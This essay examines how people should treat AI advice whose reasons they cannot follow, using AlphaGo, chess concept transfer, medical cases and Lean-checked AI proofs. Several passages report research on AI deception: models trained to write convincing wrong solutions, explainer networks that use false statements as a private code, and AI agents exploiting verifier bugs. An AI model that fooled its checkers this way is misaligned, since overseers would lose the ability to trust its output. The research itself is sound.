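# Following advice from AI systems whose reasons people cannot be given

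## Verdicts without usable reasons

AI systems now advise people in fields where the systems outperform them, including board games, some kinds of medical diagnosis and a growing part of mathematics. Often a system gives a move, a treatment or an answer without reasons a person could follow, and someone has to decide what to do with it. The problem is partly old, since patients have always taken medicines on the word of doctors whose reasoning they could not reproduce. But those doctors belong to a profession whose members can question one another in terms they share. With an AI system, there may be nobody, including its builders, who can say why the advice is good.

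The best-known example comes from Go, a board game in which two players place black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo, playing black, placed a stone on the fifth line from the right-hand edge, diagonally next to a white stone on the fourth. This move, called a shoulder hit, is routine against a stone on the third line, but players had long thought that using it against a stone on the fourth gave the opponent too much solid territory along the side.

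DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake. Kahn (2019) writes in *Learning to love the bot* that experts assumed the person placing AlphaGo's stones had put one in the wrong spot. Lee thought for more than twelve minutes before he answered, and went on to lose. Hassabis writes that about a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. On Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, Lee says he had thought the program was merely a calculating machine, but the move changed his mind and he concluded, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

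After the match, Google put the chance that a human would play the move at 1 in 10,000. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, traces this figure to a neural network in the program that had learned, from about 30 million moves by strong players on an online server, to predict what such a player would do next. The figure therefore measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was. To judge quality, the program used a second network, which had learned from 30 million games of self-play to score positions by the chance of winning. A search through possible continuations used those scores and selected a move that the first network had rated very unlikely. Google gave the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one AlphaGo lost.

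Suppose AlphaGo had been Lee's adviser instead of his opponent and had recommended move 37. Its engineers could have shown him an estimated chance of winning and a large tree of positions. He could not have learned from either why the stone belonged there, and Kahn reports that the reasons for the move puzzled even DeepMind's researchers. Later analysis supports the move. KataGo, a newer Go program, would make one preparatory exchange and then play the same stone, according to AI Sensei's online game review *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019). But a player deciding at move 37 could not have seen the next hundred moves or consulted KataGo.

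Here the *adviser* is the AI system that makes a recommendation, and the *advisee* is the person or institution that must decide. A *verdict* is a recommendation or answer without grounds the advisee can use. *Usable reasons* are grounds the advisee can grasp well enough to check them, combine them with existing knowledge and apply them to a new case. The tree of positions is accurate information about how AlphaGo chose, but it would not have been a usable reason for Lee. A usable reason would have been something like "the centre is worth more here than the side you give away".

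*Reliability* is how often the adviser's verdicts are right in a stated class of cases. The class has to be stated because a record in one class does not automatically transfer to another. AlphaGo won four games out of five, but that record does not measure the reliability of its single moves. Just after Lee's move 78, it still estimated its chance of winning at about 70 percent, although the position was turning against it.

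### Where the reasons get lost

What would help an advisee depends on why she lacks usable reasons. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of opacity in machine-learning systems. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or state, perhaps to protect a trade secret or to stop spammers from learning how to evade a filter. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people affected by a program cannot read its code even when it is published. The third comes from machine learning itself, because mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions does not match the way people reason and look for meaning. One of Burrell's examples is a network that reads handwritten digits. It does not break the task into parts a person would recognise, such as finding a loop or a horizontal bar, and a programmer who inspects it finds numerical weights.

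Disclosure can fix opacity caused by secrecy, and training or a hired expert can fix opacity caused by technical illiteracy. Neither helps much with the opacity that comes from machine learning itself. It is useful for an advisee to distinguish two forms of this opacity, since reasons can be too long for anyone to survey or can depend on concepts that people lack.

The standard definition of epistemic opacity is older than today's AI systems and concerns computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly, the steps that bear on whether its result is justified. The process is *essentially* opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all, however much she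 studies it. Humphreys thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque, because they are so fast and complex that no person or group could in practice reproduce or understand them. He grants that large scientific collaborations are similar, since no single member understands the whole, but he thinks their opacity has very different sources. Members of a collaboration can at least return a doubtful step to the colleague who did it.

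The definition sets a high standard, since it counts a process as essentially opaque unless people can know *all* its relevant elements. A weather forecaster cannot follow the billions of operations inside her model, but she can still explain that rain is coming because a cold front is moving in from the west. So essential opacity in a process does not by itself rule out usable reasons for the result. Humphreys also allows that the opacity between a model and its application would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations now solvable only by computation. This conflicts slightly with the word "impossible". The best reading is probably that the old computation would remain just as opaque, but people would have another way to reach the same answer.

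The source of the opacity is also disputed. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) objects that accounts following Humphreys trace it to a limitation of the person, such as her skill or nature, and argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning has another source. If he is right, more training or even greater intelligence might not help the person being advised.

Missing concepts are a separate obstacle, since people may not understand even a short reason if it mentions a concept they lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) trace superhuman ability to three possible sources: computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not yet have. They represent human and machine knowledge as overlapping sets, H and M, and focus on the part of M outside H. Their prominent example is Move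 37. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one agent can pass to another to help with a task. For example, someone who learns what a beak is can use that knowledge to identify birds. People may therefore be able to learn the concepts they lack, and the paper reports some success in teaching new chess concepts to grandmasters.

The reasons for move 37 were probably unavailable to Lee because they were too long or because they relied on concepts he lacked. Secrecy is an unlikely explanation, since DeepMind had published its method, and Lee was well trained in Go. It is hard to tell from outside whether length or missing concepts was the obstacle. There was something general to learn from the move if it rested on an idea about the fifth line, but not if it was good only because a great many particular variations happened to work out.

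The history of Go since then suggests some of each. Professionals now train with AI programs daily and have dropped many of the traditional opening sequences, according to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, so much of what looked strange in 2016 was learnable. But the same report describes a match in July 2026 between KataGo and Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, who spends more than ten hours a day with such programs. Shin had a two-stone handicap in his favour and lost the first game. He said he had not expected the program's third move at all, and that it had undone everything he had prepared. He recovered to win the series 2–1, according to 권's report for a Korean daily, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (2026).

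### What an advisee loses with the reasons

In an invented case, a neurologist is treating a man whose seizures have continued for months although she has prescribed a standard drug. The hospital's AI adviser, which has access to his record, recommends switching him to a second drug but gives no reasons she can use.

She cannot check the recommendation. It may rest on a blood test that seems to show liver damage only because the laboratory mixed up two samples. If she knew that the recommendation depended on this test, she might notice that the value made no sense for this man and repeat the test. Without the reasons, she cannot tell advice based on a mix-up from advice based on an insight. Kahn raises the same problem for company directors. A board that always sided with common sense would reject a move like move 37, but if it gave up common sense, it would need some other way to tell such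 a move from the crashes of two Boeing 737 Max aircraft, whose pilots could not easily see that an automatic system was acting on faulty sensor data.

She also cannot combine the recommendation with what she alone knows. On his way out, the patient admits that he has been skipping most of his tablets, which his record doesn't show. If the adviser recommended the switch because the first drug had failed, the admission removes the case for switching, since he has hardly tried that drug. If the reason was his liver, the admission changes nothing. Without knowing the reason, she cannot tell whether the admission matters. She could enter it and ask again, and often she should. But that works only for facts she thinks to report and the system can take in, and she would still get a verdict without usable reasons.

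A week later the neurologist sees a woman with similar seizures, who takes her tablets as prescribed and has a healthy liver. If the neurologist knew that the man's liver was the only reason for switching his drug, she would know that his case gives her no reason to switch this woman's. But she knows only that the adviser once recommended the second drug for someone who resembled this patient in some respects and differed in others. She can consult the adviser about each patient, but after a hundred consultations she may understand little more about epilepsy than she did at the start.

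How much each loss matters depends on the field. In Go both players see the whole board, so Lee could not have had relevant information that the program lacked. In medicine the person being advised has such information all the time. Move 37 is therefore a rather favourable example for arguing that people should simply follow the better player's advice.

### What is best, and what she ought to do

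Whether the neurologist should switch the drug is still open. Moral philosophers distinguish two senses of "should" here. A person *objectively* ought to do whatever is best given all the facts, including undiscovered ones, and *subjectively* ought to do whatever is most reasonable given her evidence.

Frank Jackson (1991), in *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection*, described a case in which what a doctor ought to do given all the facts differs from what she ought to do given her evidence. She can treat a patient's skin complaint with one of three drugs. Drug A will very probably bring partial relief. Of drugs B and C, one will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, and she cannot tell which is which. She ought to prescribe the cure given all the facts, but her evidence supports prescribing A, although she knows that A is not the best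 of the three.

Suppose the doctor in Jackson's case has an adviser that answers "B" and offers nothing more. This answer is evidence about which drug is the cure, much as a laboratory result would be. How much it should influence her choice depends on the stakes and on the probability *p* that it is right. If a complete cure counts for 100, partial relief for 90 and death for −10,000, and A is certain to bring partial relief, then prescribing B has an expected value of 100*p* − 10,000(1 − *p*). This exceeds 90 only if *p* is above roughly 0.999. At a *p* of 0.99, the doctor would be right to believe that B is the cure, but she should still prescribe A. If the wrong drug did nothing, and so counted for 0, any *p* above 0.9 would be enough to justify prescribing B.

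She has evidence that B is the cure, which plainly includes the adviser's verdict, but she does not have the fact itself. The case therefore shows what is wrong with two quick arguments. The first is that she ought to do what the adviser recommends because it knows best, which confuses the objective sense of "ought" with the subjective one. The second is that she ought not to give B because she has no reason of her own for giving it, which ignores the verdict as evidence.

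But the neurologist has to estimate *p* from the adviser's record in similar cases, and without its reasons she can hardly tell which cases are similar. The adviser may do badly specifically with patients who secretly skip their tablets, for example. If her own reading of the case points the other way, she has to decide how much that counts against a system with a better record than hers. She may also doubt whether the adviser is aiming at the patient's good. Even if she satisfies herself on all these points, the patient may still ask why he should change his medicine, and she can only answer that the system recommended it.

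## Finding out whether the reasons can be taught or translated

Before the neurologist settles for that answer, she or her hospital could try to find out whether the adviser's reasons are beyond people or just haven't been translated yet. If they are only untranslated, teaching them could give her reasons she can use. If they are beyond people, the hospital would do better to work on checking the adviser's verdicts and measuring its reliability.

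Researchers have studied this most closely in chess, using DeepMind's AlphaZero. The program learned the game entirely by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts in the activity of its network. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) later studied another network that plays at grandmaster level, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They could read off concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 percent accuracy in the deeper layers that drive its strength. So people already have names for a good part of what these programs use, and the unnamed part seems to lie closer to the choice of move.

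### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the journal version of their 2023 preprint, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for the part of AlphaZero's knowledge that people have no names for. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, slightly different in strength, disagreed about the best move. The disagreement probably came from something the program had learned late in its training.

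In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. Every position along a line gives rise to a pattern of activity in the network, which is a long list of numbers, *z*. Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a direction among these patterns, given by a vector *v*, so that the product *v · z* measures how strongly the concept is present. They looked for a vector that satisfies

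*v · z*⁺ ≥ *v · z*⁻

at every step, where *z*⁺ comes from the preferred line and *z*⁻ from a rejected one. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Many vectors can meet these conditions, so they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to set most entries to zero and leave a sparse vector. (In practice the inequality needs a margin, since a vector made up only of zeros would otherwise win.) This is a convex optimisation problem, which means that a computer cannot get stuck at a solution that is merely better than its neighbours.

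The method yields many vectors, and most are useless or already familiar to players. Schut and colleagues first kept only those that another AI could learn. For each vector, they collected more positions, called prototypes, that met the same conditions. They then took an early snapshot of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than a fifth of these prototypes. They trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same snapshot on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the vectors.

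To test for novelty, the researchers tried to rebuild each remaining vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games and, separately, from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1 percent. About 17 candidates in every thousand passed both filters. A concept that passes is less present in grandmasters' games than in AlphaZero's, at least as AlphaZero's network represents them, but a grandmaster may still have thought of it.

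One of the surviving concepts appears in a position where White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened black king. According to the preprint by Schut and colleagues, most players would continue the attack by capturing on the square h5 with a rook, and the grandmaster who saw the position chose this too. AlphaZero plays Qc1, moving the queen back to White's first row so that the pieces can regroup on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the black king and gives Black time to prepare, but it is the only plan AlphaZero found that keeps White's advantage. The researchers describe the concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

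Four grandmasters, who had all held world championship titles, then tried to learn concepts of this kind. Each first attempted four puzzles for every concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, but with no explanation or hint about which puzzles shared a concept. Finally, they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

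| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two.

The study tested only four grandmasters, each on so few puzzles that a couple of easier ones in the second set could explain much of a player's gain. It also lacked a control group of grandmasters who studied other positions, which matters because the snapshots of AlphaZero trained on random positions also improved, though less. The grandmasters may just have learned to expect strange moves, since anyone who has just watched AlphaZero retreat its queen from a promising attack will look harder at retreats. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that players this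 strong look for non-obvious moves anyway. They call their result a proof of concept.

It is also unclear whether the grandmasters acquired usable reasons or only a feel for the right move. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to e3. AlphaZero first put it on g5, let Black chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated it to e3. This seemingly pointless detour matters because White gives up the queen a few moves later, and the sacrifice works only because the pawn's advance has weakened the black king. Without that advance, White would be losing. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. A competent player can follow the reason for the detour, check it and look for similar chances elsewhere, but nobody has produced a comparable explanation for Qc1.

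A success of this kind would show that people can learn a concept, but a failure would not show that they can't, because the examples may have been poor or the time too short. The search also misses any concept that does not correspond to a single sparse direction in the network. A hospital that tried something similar with its adviser could discover that some of the reasons are teachable, but it could not determine which ones are not.

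### What Go players learned

The records of professional Go provide far more data, though from a less controlled setting. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo to estimate how much lower the player's chance of winning was after each move than it would have been after the program's own choice. The average quality of moves had changed little in 66 years, but it rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) had already made this kind of comparison and found that players were adapting to AI.

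The professionals probably did more than memorise the programs' moves. When Shin and colleagues excluded the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40 percent of all human moves, they found that the quality of the rest had risen too. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50. By move 21, 99 percent of games differ from every earlier recorded game, so players were very unlikely to have a memorised answer ready. Replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred line also improved.

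Before the programs arrived, the first move that departed from all recorded games was about 0.6 percentage points worse than other moves, with the player and the stage of the game held constant. Afterwards, it was about 0.1 points worse. The professionals were trying new moves earlier in their games and choosing better ones, so they had probably learned something general.

Shin and colleagues do not claim to have established what caused the improvement. One weakness is that KataGo is itself a superhuman program, so it may give high scores to a habit copied from such programs even if the habit is partly a matter of style. Since these programs beat human professionals, this probably explains only a small part of the improvement.

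The professionals could learn without explanations because they could enter any position into a program, try a different move and see at once how the evaluation changed. Even after years of this training, Shin Jinseo met a third move he had not expected. The neurologist cannot go back and treat the same man with the other drug, and she may wait months to learn how he does on the first. The Go records therefore give her little reason to expect to absorb her adviser's knowledge just by working alongside it.

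### New words for machine concepts

Chess players use words like "fork" and "pin" to explain moves without describing the same pattern each time, but they have no such word for the idea behind Qc1. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose that people coin new words for the concepts machines use. A full record of a network's calculations is exact but too long to be useful, while a remark such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for position" is too vague to help anyone trust or control the program. A good word would be shorter than the record and more precise than the remark, and people could combine it with words they already have. New words would also help researchers remember that a pattern they are tempted to call "sentiment" may differ from what people mean by sentiment.

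One objection is that existing language is enough, since people can always describe a new idea at greater length. Hewitt and colleagues answer that we could also manage without the word "house" by describing a house every time, but it would then be hard to form words like "houseboat". But if a long description is always possible, as this answer allows, missing words make a reason slow to convey rather than impossible to convey. Hewitt and colleagues also grant that naming a concept is different from understanding it. Players could start discussing the idea behind Qc1 as soon as it had a name, but someone would still have to work out what the idea was.

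In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a language model new words and had it describe them. They left the model, a small one called Gemma, unchanged except for an added word, whose internal representation they trained on examples such as one-sentence answers. They then asked Gemma what the word meant. Because the reply might have been made up, they replaced the word in a request with Gemma's description and measured whether it had the same effect. Across seven simple concepts, the new words closed on average 92 percent of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples. Gemma's longer descriptions closed 83 percent, but the first one-word synonym it gave closed only 25 percent.

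One of the synonyms for the word trained on one-sentence answers was "lack". When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 43 sentences to 16. The word also worked on a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Both models evidently treat "lack" as a request for brevity, which no English speaker would guess. So a description can have the right effect on a model without explaining anything to a person.

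Most of the concepts in the experiment, such as flattery and refusal, were also ones people already had. The experiment therefore gives some reason to think that a model can put into words what it has learned from examples, but it hardly tests whether a model could do this for a concept that people lack.

### Explanations that only sound right

A wrong explanation that an advisee understands can be more dangerous to her than one she cannot understand. A *faithful explanation* describes what produced the verdict. A plausible one fits what she already believes about how such a verdict is reached, and it may be unfaithful.

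Suppose the neurologist's adviser recommends the second drug and this time mentions a slightly raised liver value, which counts somewhat against the first drug but would not decide the choice alone. The recommendation actually came from a pattern linked to the clinic that referred the patient. The neurologist repeats the blood test, gets the same value and trusts the recommendation more, although the value did not affect it. When the patient admits to skipping his tablets, she thinks this is irrelevant because she believes the reason was his liver. If the adviser had given no explanation, she would at least have known that she could not tell whether the missed tablets mattered.

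The damage can be large. Suppose Jackson's doctor, with the same values as before, has an adviser that is right 99 percent of the time. Without an explanation, she should prescribe the safe drug, worth 90. Now suppose the adviser adds a convincing explanation that it would have given just as fluently if it had been wrong. The explanation is no evidence that the adviser is right, but it raises her confidence to 99.95 percent, so she prescribes the drug the adviser named. The chance that this drug is the right one is still 99 percent, so the expected value of her choice is −1.

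Language models now often write out their reasoning before they answer, but a reader who agrees with every line may still not have checked the argument. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that each step can follow smoothly from the one before while the whole text leaves out something essential that only a strong model could fill in.

Automatic tests of faithfulness can also mislead. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) examined a method in which one network describes a language model's internal activity in words and a second network tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. Users of the method tend to take a good reconstruction as a sign that the description is faithful. Dingeto replaced a sample of 1,517 specific claims with false alternatives, one at a time. The reconstruction depended noticeably on only about 2 percent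 of them, although the descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The high score seems to come from getting the general topic right. The 2 percent is a lower bound, because the test is not very sensitive. In artificial examples where Dingeto knew the true content, networks trained together also came to rely on false statements as a sort of private code.

Dingeto's remedy is to train the language model so that a simple independent test can read chosen facts from its activity. In a small model trained this way, the test rated a true claim above a false one about 96 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent without the training. A hospital could perhaps use something similar to find out whether its adviser had registered the liver value, but not whether that value had determined the recommendation. The method also cannot reveal a concept that nobody has thought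 of, because someone has to choose the facts in advance.

### What checkable reasons cost

People can ask an AI adviser for an argument they can check, without learning how it reached its answer. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI call this checkability legibility and distinguish it from an account of the model's own reasoning. They trained a language model on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. It became accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and made more mistakes.

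The researchers then trained the model together with a much smaller one that had to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They instructed the large model to write either a correct solution or a deliberately wrong one, and rewarded it for convincing the small model. Ideally, the small model would learn to accept every correct solution and reject every deliberately wrong one. After several rounds, more of the large model's honest solutions had the right answer, and people could judge them as well as they had judged those from before training. In a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed, people found the deliberately wrong solutions harder to catch as training went on.

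The honest solutions were still less accurate than those of the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy at 60 percent for the honest solutions and 80 percent for the correctness-only model, and they avoided the loss in a small experiment. They let one model solve the problem and trained another to rewrite the solution in a checkable form while keeping the answer. The solver alone got 57.0 percent of the answers right and the pair got 56.9 percent, while a single model trained in roughly the older way got 22.3 percent. They note that the single model had no room to work on the problem before writing its proof, which may explain part of its lower score.

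Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to judge. They also call a rewriting faithful if it reaches the same final answer, a much weaker standard than reporting what produced that answer. The difference is harmless in mathematics, because a valid argument proves its conclusion whoever thought of it. But the case for switching a patient's drug usually rests on probabilities and many details of his record, so an argument for the switch that a second model generates afterwards may be the same sort of plausible story that misled the neurologist.

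Some years before these experiments, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen described a similar problem among human experts. In *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022), he starts from Onora O'Neill's complaint that demands for transparency lead people to hide their real reasons and invent others for the public. Nguyen thinks these demands can also change what experts decide. Experts often act on reasons that outsiders cannot appreciate without the same training or experience. If experts must justify every decision to outsiders, they will be under pressure to make only decisions they can defend publicly. A doctor might stop acting on a well-founded sense that something is wrong with a patient because she could not defend it to a hospital board. Nguyen accepts that transparency exposes corruption and bias, but he thinks it also undermines experts' skill.

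His argument applies fairly well to AI advisers. If developers reward an adviser for giving reasons that people accept, it may stop recommending moves like move 37, or it may recommend them and give invented reasons. The loss of accuracy in Kirchner and colleagues' work looks like an example of the first problem, and the false but effective wording that Dingeto found resembles the second. Kim and Lee's method guards against the first problem by leaving the solver unchanged, but it asks for the argument after the decision, which makes it easier to invent reasons.

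However, human experts have colleagues who could spot incompetence or fraud, and an AI adviser may not, so there is more to gain from making the AI answer to outsiders. Developers can also measure what they lose by imposing this requirement if they train the same model with and without it, which nobody can do with a doctor.

It is sometimes worth accepting fewer right answers in exchange for reasons people can check. Suppose Jackson's doctor can choose between an adviser that names the right drug 80 percent of the time without reasons and one that gives her a proof she can check in 60 percent of cases and otherwise gives no advice. A cure is worth 100 and the safe drug 90. The first adviser doesn't help her, because she should still prescribe the safe drug when the advice is only 80 percent reliable. With the second, she can prescribe the cure whenever she has a proof and the safe drug otherwise,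 for an average of 96. In a friendly game of Go, where a bad move does little harm and there is no safe move, she would do better with the first kind of adviser.

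## Checking a verdict without understanding the reasons

Jackson's doctor can check a proof without understanding it. Suppose a colleague tells her that 8,051 is not a prime number because it equals 83 × 97. She can multiply the two numbers and confirm that he is right without knowing how he found them. The two factors are a *certificate*, something supplied with a verdict that lets a person or a program check it without understanding why it is true. A certificate this small also shows why the claim is true, but nobody has yet learned that from the most famous certificate of recent years.

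On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which turns one complex number into another. The function's zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Some of them lie at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, all the others have a real part of 1/2.

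Alpöge published the proof only as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. A written version runs to 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge also posted a short note sketching the argument, but experts could make no sense of it. One of them told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization." Yet the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), although the people who maintain Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, had not read the 17 million lines either.

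### What Lean's kernel does

Mathematicians usually leave out steps that their readers can fill in, but a proof in Lean has to include every step, down to the axioms. Lean represents a statement as a type, which is roughly a specification, and a proof as an object that meets it. For example, a proof of "if P, then Q" is a procedure that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Applying this procedure to a proof of P gives a proof of Q. If someone tries to apply it to a proof of some other statement R, Lean rejects the combination because the types don't match.

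A small program called the kernel makes these comparisons, and Lean counts a theorem as proved only if the kernel accepts every part, as the Lean developer Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*. The kernel examines one part at a time, so a longer proof only takes more time and memory to check. The check is the same whoever or whatever wrote the proof, so a mathematician who relies on it doesn't have to trust Claude, Alpöge or Anthropic, or know how often Claude's earlier proofs were right. She does have to make sure that the kernel checked the right statement and worked properly.

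### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained how to do this for AI-written code in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. He asks four questions, which Torres (2026) lists in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*: whether the Lean version of the theorem means the same as the ordinary one, whether all the code compiles, whether the result it proves is that theorem, and whether the proof exploits a bug in Lean's kernel.

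Checking that the formal statement matches the intended theorem takes the most human judgment. Buzzard gives a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and every *n* of at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* does not equal *cⁿ*. It is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This kind of mistake does little harm, because nobody will be able to prove the statement.

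A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built one into Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. His version used a subtraction that stops at zero, so 3 + 3 − 20 counts as 0, and the primes 3 and 3 pass as a solution for 20. They also pass for every other even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks correctly accepted his proof, because the statement he had submitted was true, even though it wasn't Goldbach's conjecture.

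This risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement Alpöge proved is only a couple of lines long and was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Other theorems are much harder to state. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Buzzard writes on Xena that he has yet to meet anyone who claims to have checked all the important ones carefully. He also counts about 38 of the 290 theorems OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

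To compile the code, Lean has to read all of it and build every proof, which can be difficult for practical reasons. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He refused to make any claims about the proof until the company gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Andrew Sutherland of MIT had a result for the Riemann proof within hours. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules, the files that make up the code, compiled without errors. Dozens of other people soon reported the same.

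Code can compile yet prove something other than the theorem it names, for example because its author added an axiom or changed a definition the statement depends on. Sutherland found that the theorem used only Lean's three standard axioms and that the Mathlib files were identical to the official ones. Members of the Lean community then stated the theorem in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

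Buzzard's last question arises because the kernel is software too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), traces this to a missing check in the kernel, which made it possible to prove a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. An outdated version of nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted the disproof, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had fixed a week earlier. The Lean team had a fix ready an hour after the bug report.

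Breitner writes that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless someone asked it to. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* still groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommends the strictest checks for them. The Riemann proof went through several of these checks on the first day.

| Checker | What it is | Result Sutherland reports |
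|---|---|---|
| leanchecker | The official kernel, run again on the compiled files | Accepted all 175,187 modules |
| nanoda | An independent checker written in Rust | Accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | A checker that closely follows the official kernel | Accepted all 175,187 modules, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
| con-leche | A checker with a formal proof of its own soundness | Accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes 15 seconds |

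Some of these checkers are more independent than others. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel in July, because its author had copied that part of the kernel's design. Acceptance by Nanoda and con-leche is therefore stronger evidence for the Riemann proof than acceptance by Lean4lean.

### What people must still trust

Con-leche comes closest to removing the need to trust the kernel. Claude wrote it under Breitner's supervision, along with a proof that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can never accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, points out that the compiler that turns con-leche into a program could still have bugs. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another language with a different compiler, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows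 the same algorithm. The assurance is still slightly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound.

The set theory, which is a little stronger than the usual one, also has to be consistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) recalls that Lean's logic is consistent exactly if the standard axioms remain consistent after adding infinitely many "inaccessible" cardinals, an especially large kind of infinite number. For the Riemann hypothesis, consistency is enough, because the hypothesis is equivalent to a claim that a finite calculation would refute if it were false. In that case, Lean could in principle carry out the calculation and prove the opposite of what Alpöge proved, and a consistent system cannot prove both.

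Anyone relying on the check still has to trust the hardware, the experts who vetted Mathlib's two lines and, if she didn't run the check herself, the people who did. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, another Anthropic product, so it matters that others repeated them. Even the kernel's run is essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense, because no person could follow it step by step. But people who know no number theory can repeat it on other machines with other programs, and an error would go undetected only if all of them missed it.

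### Belief without understanding

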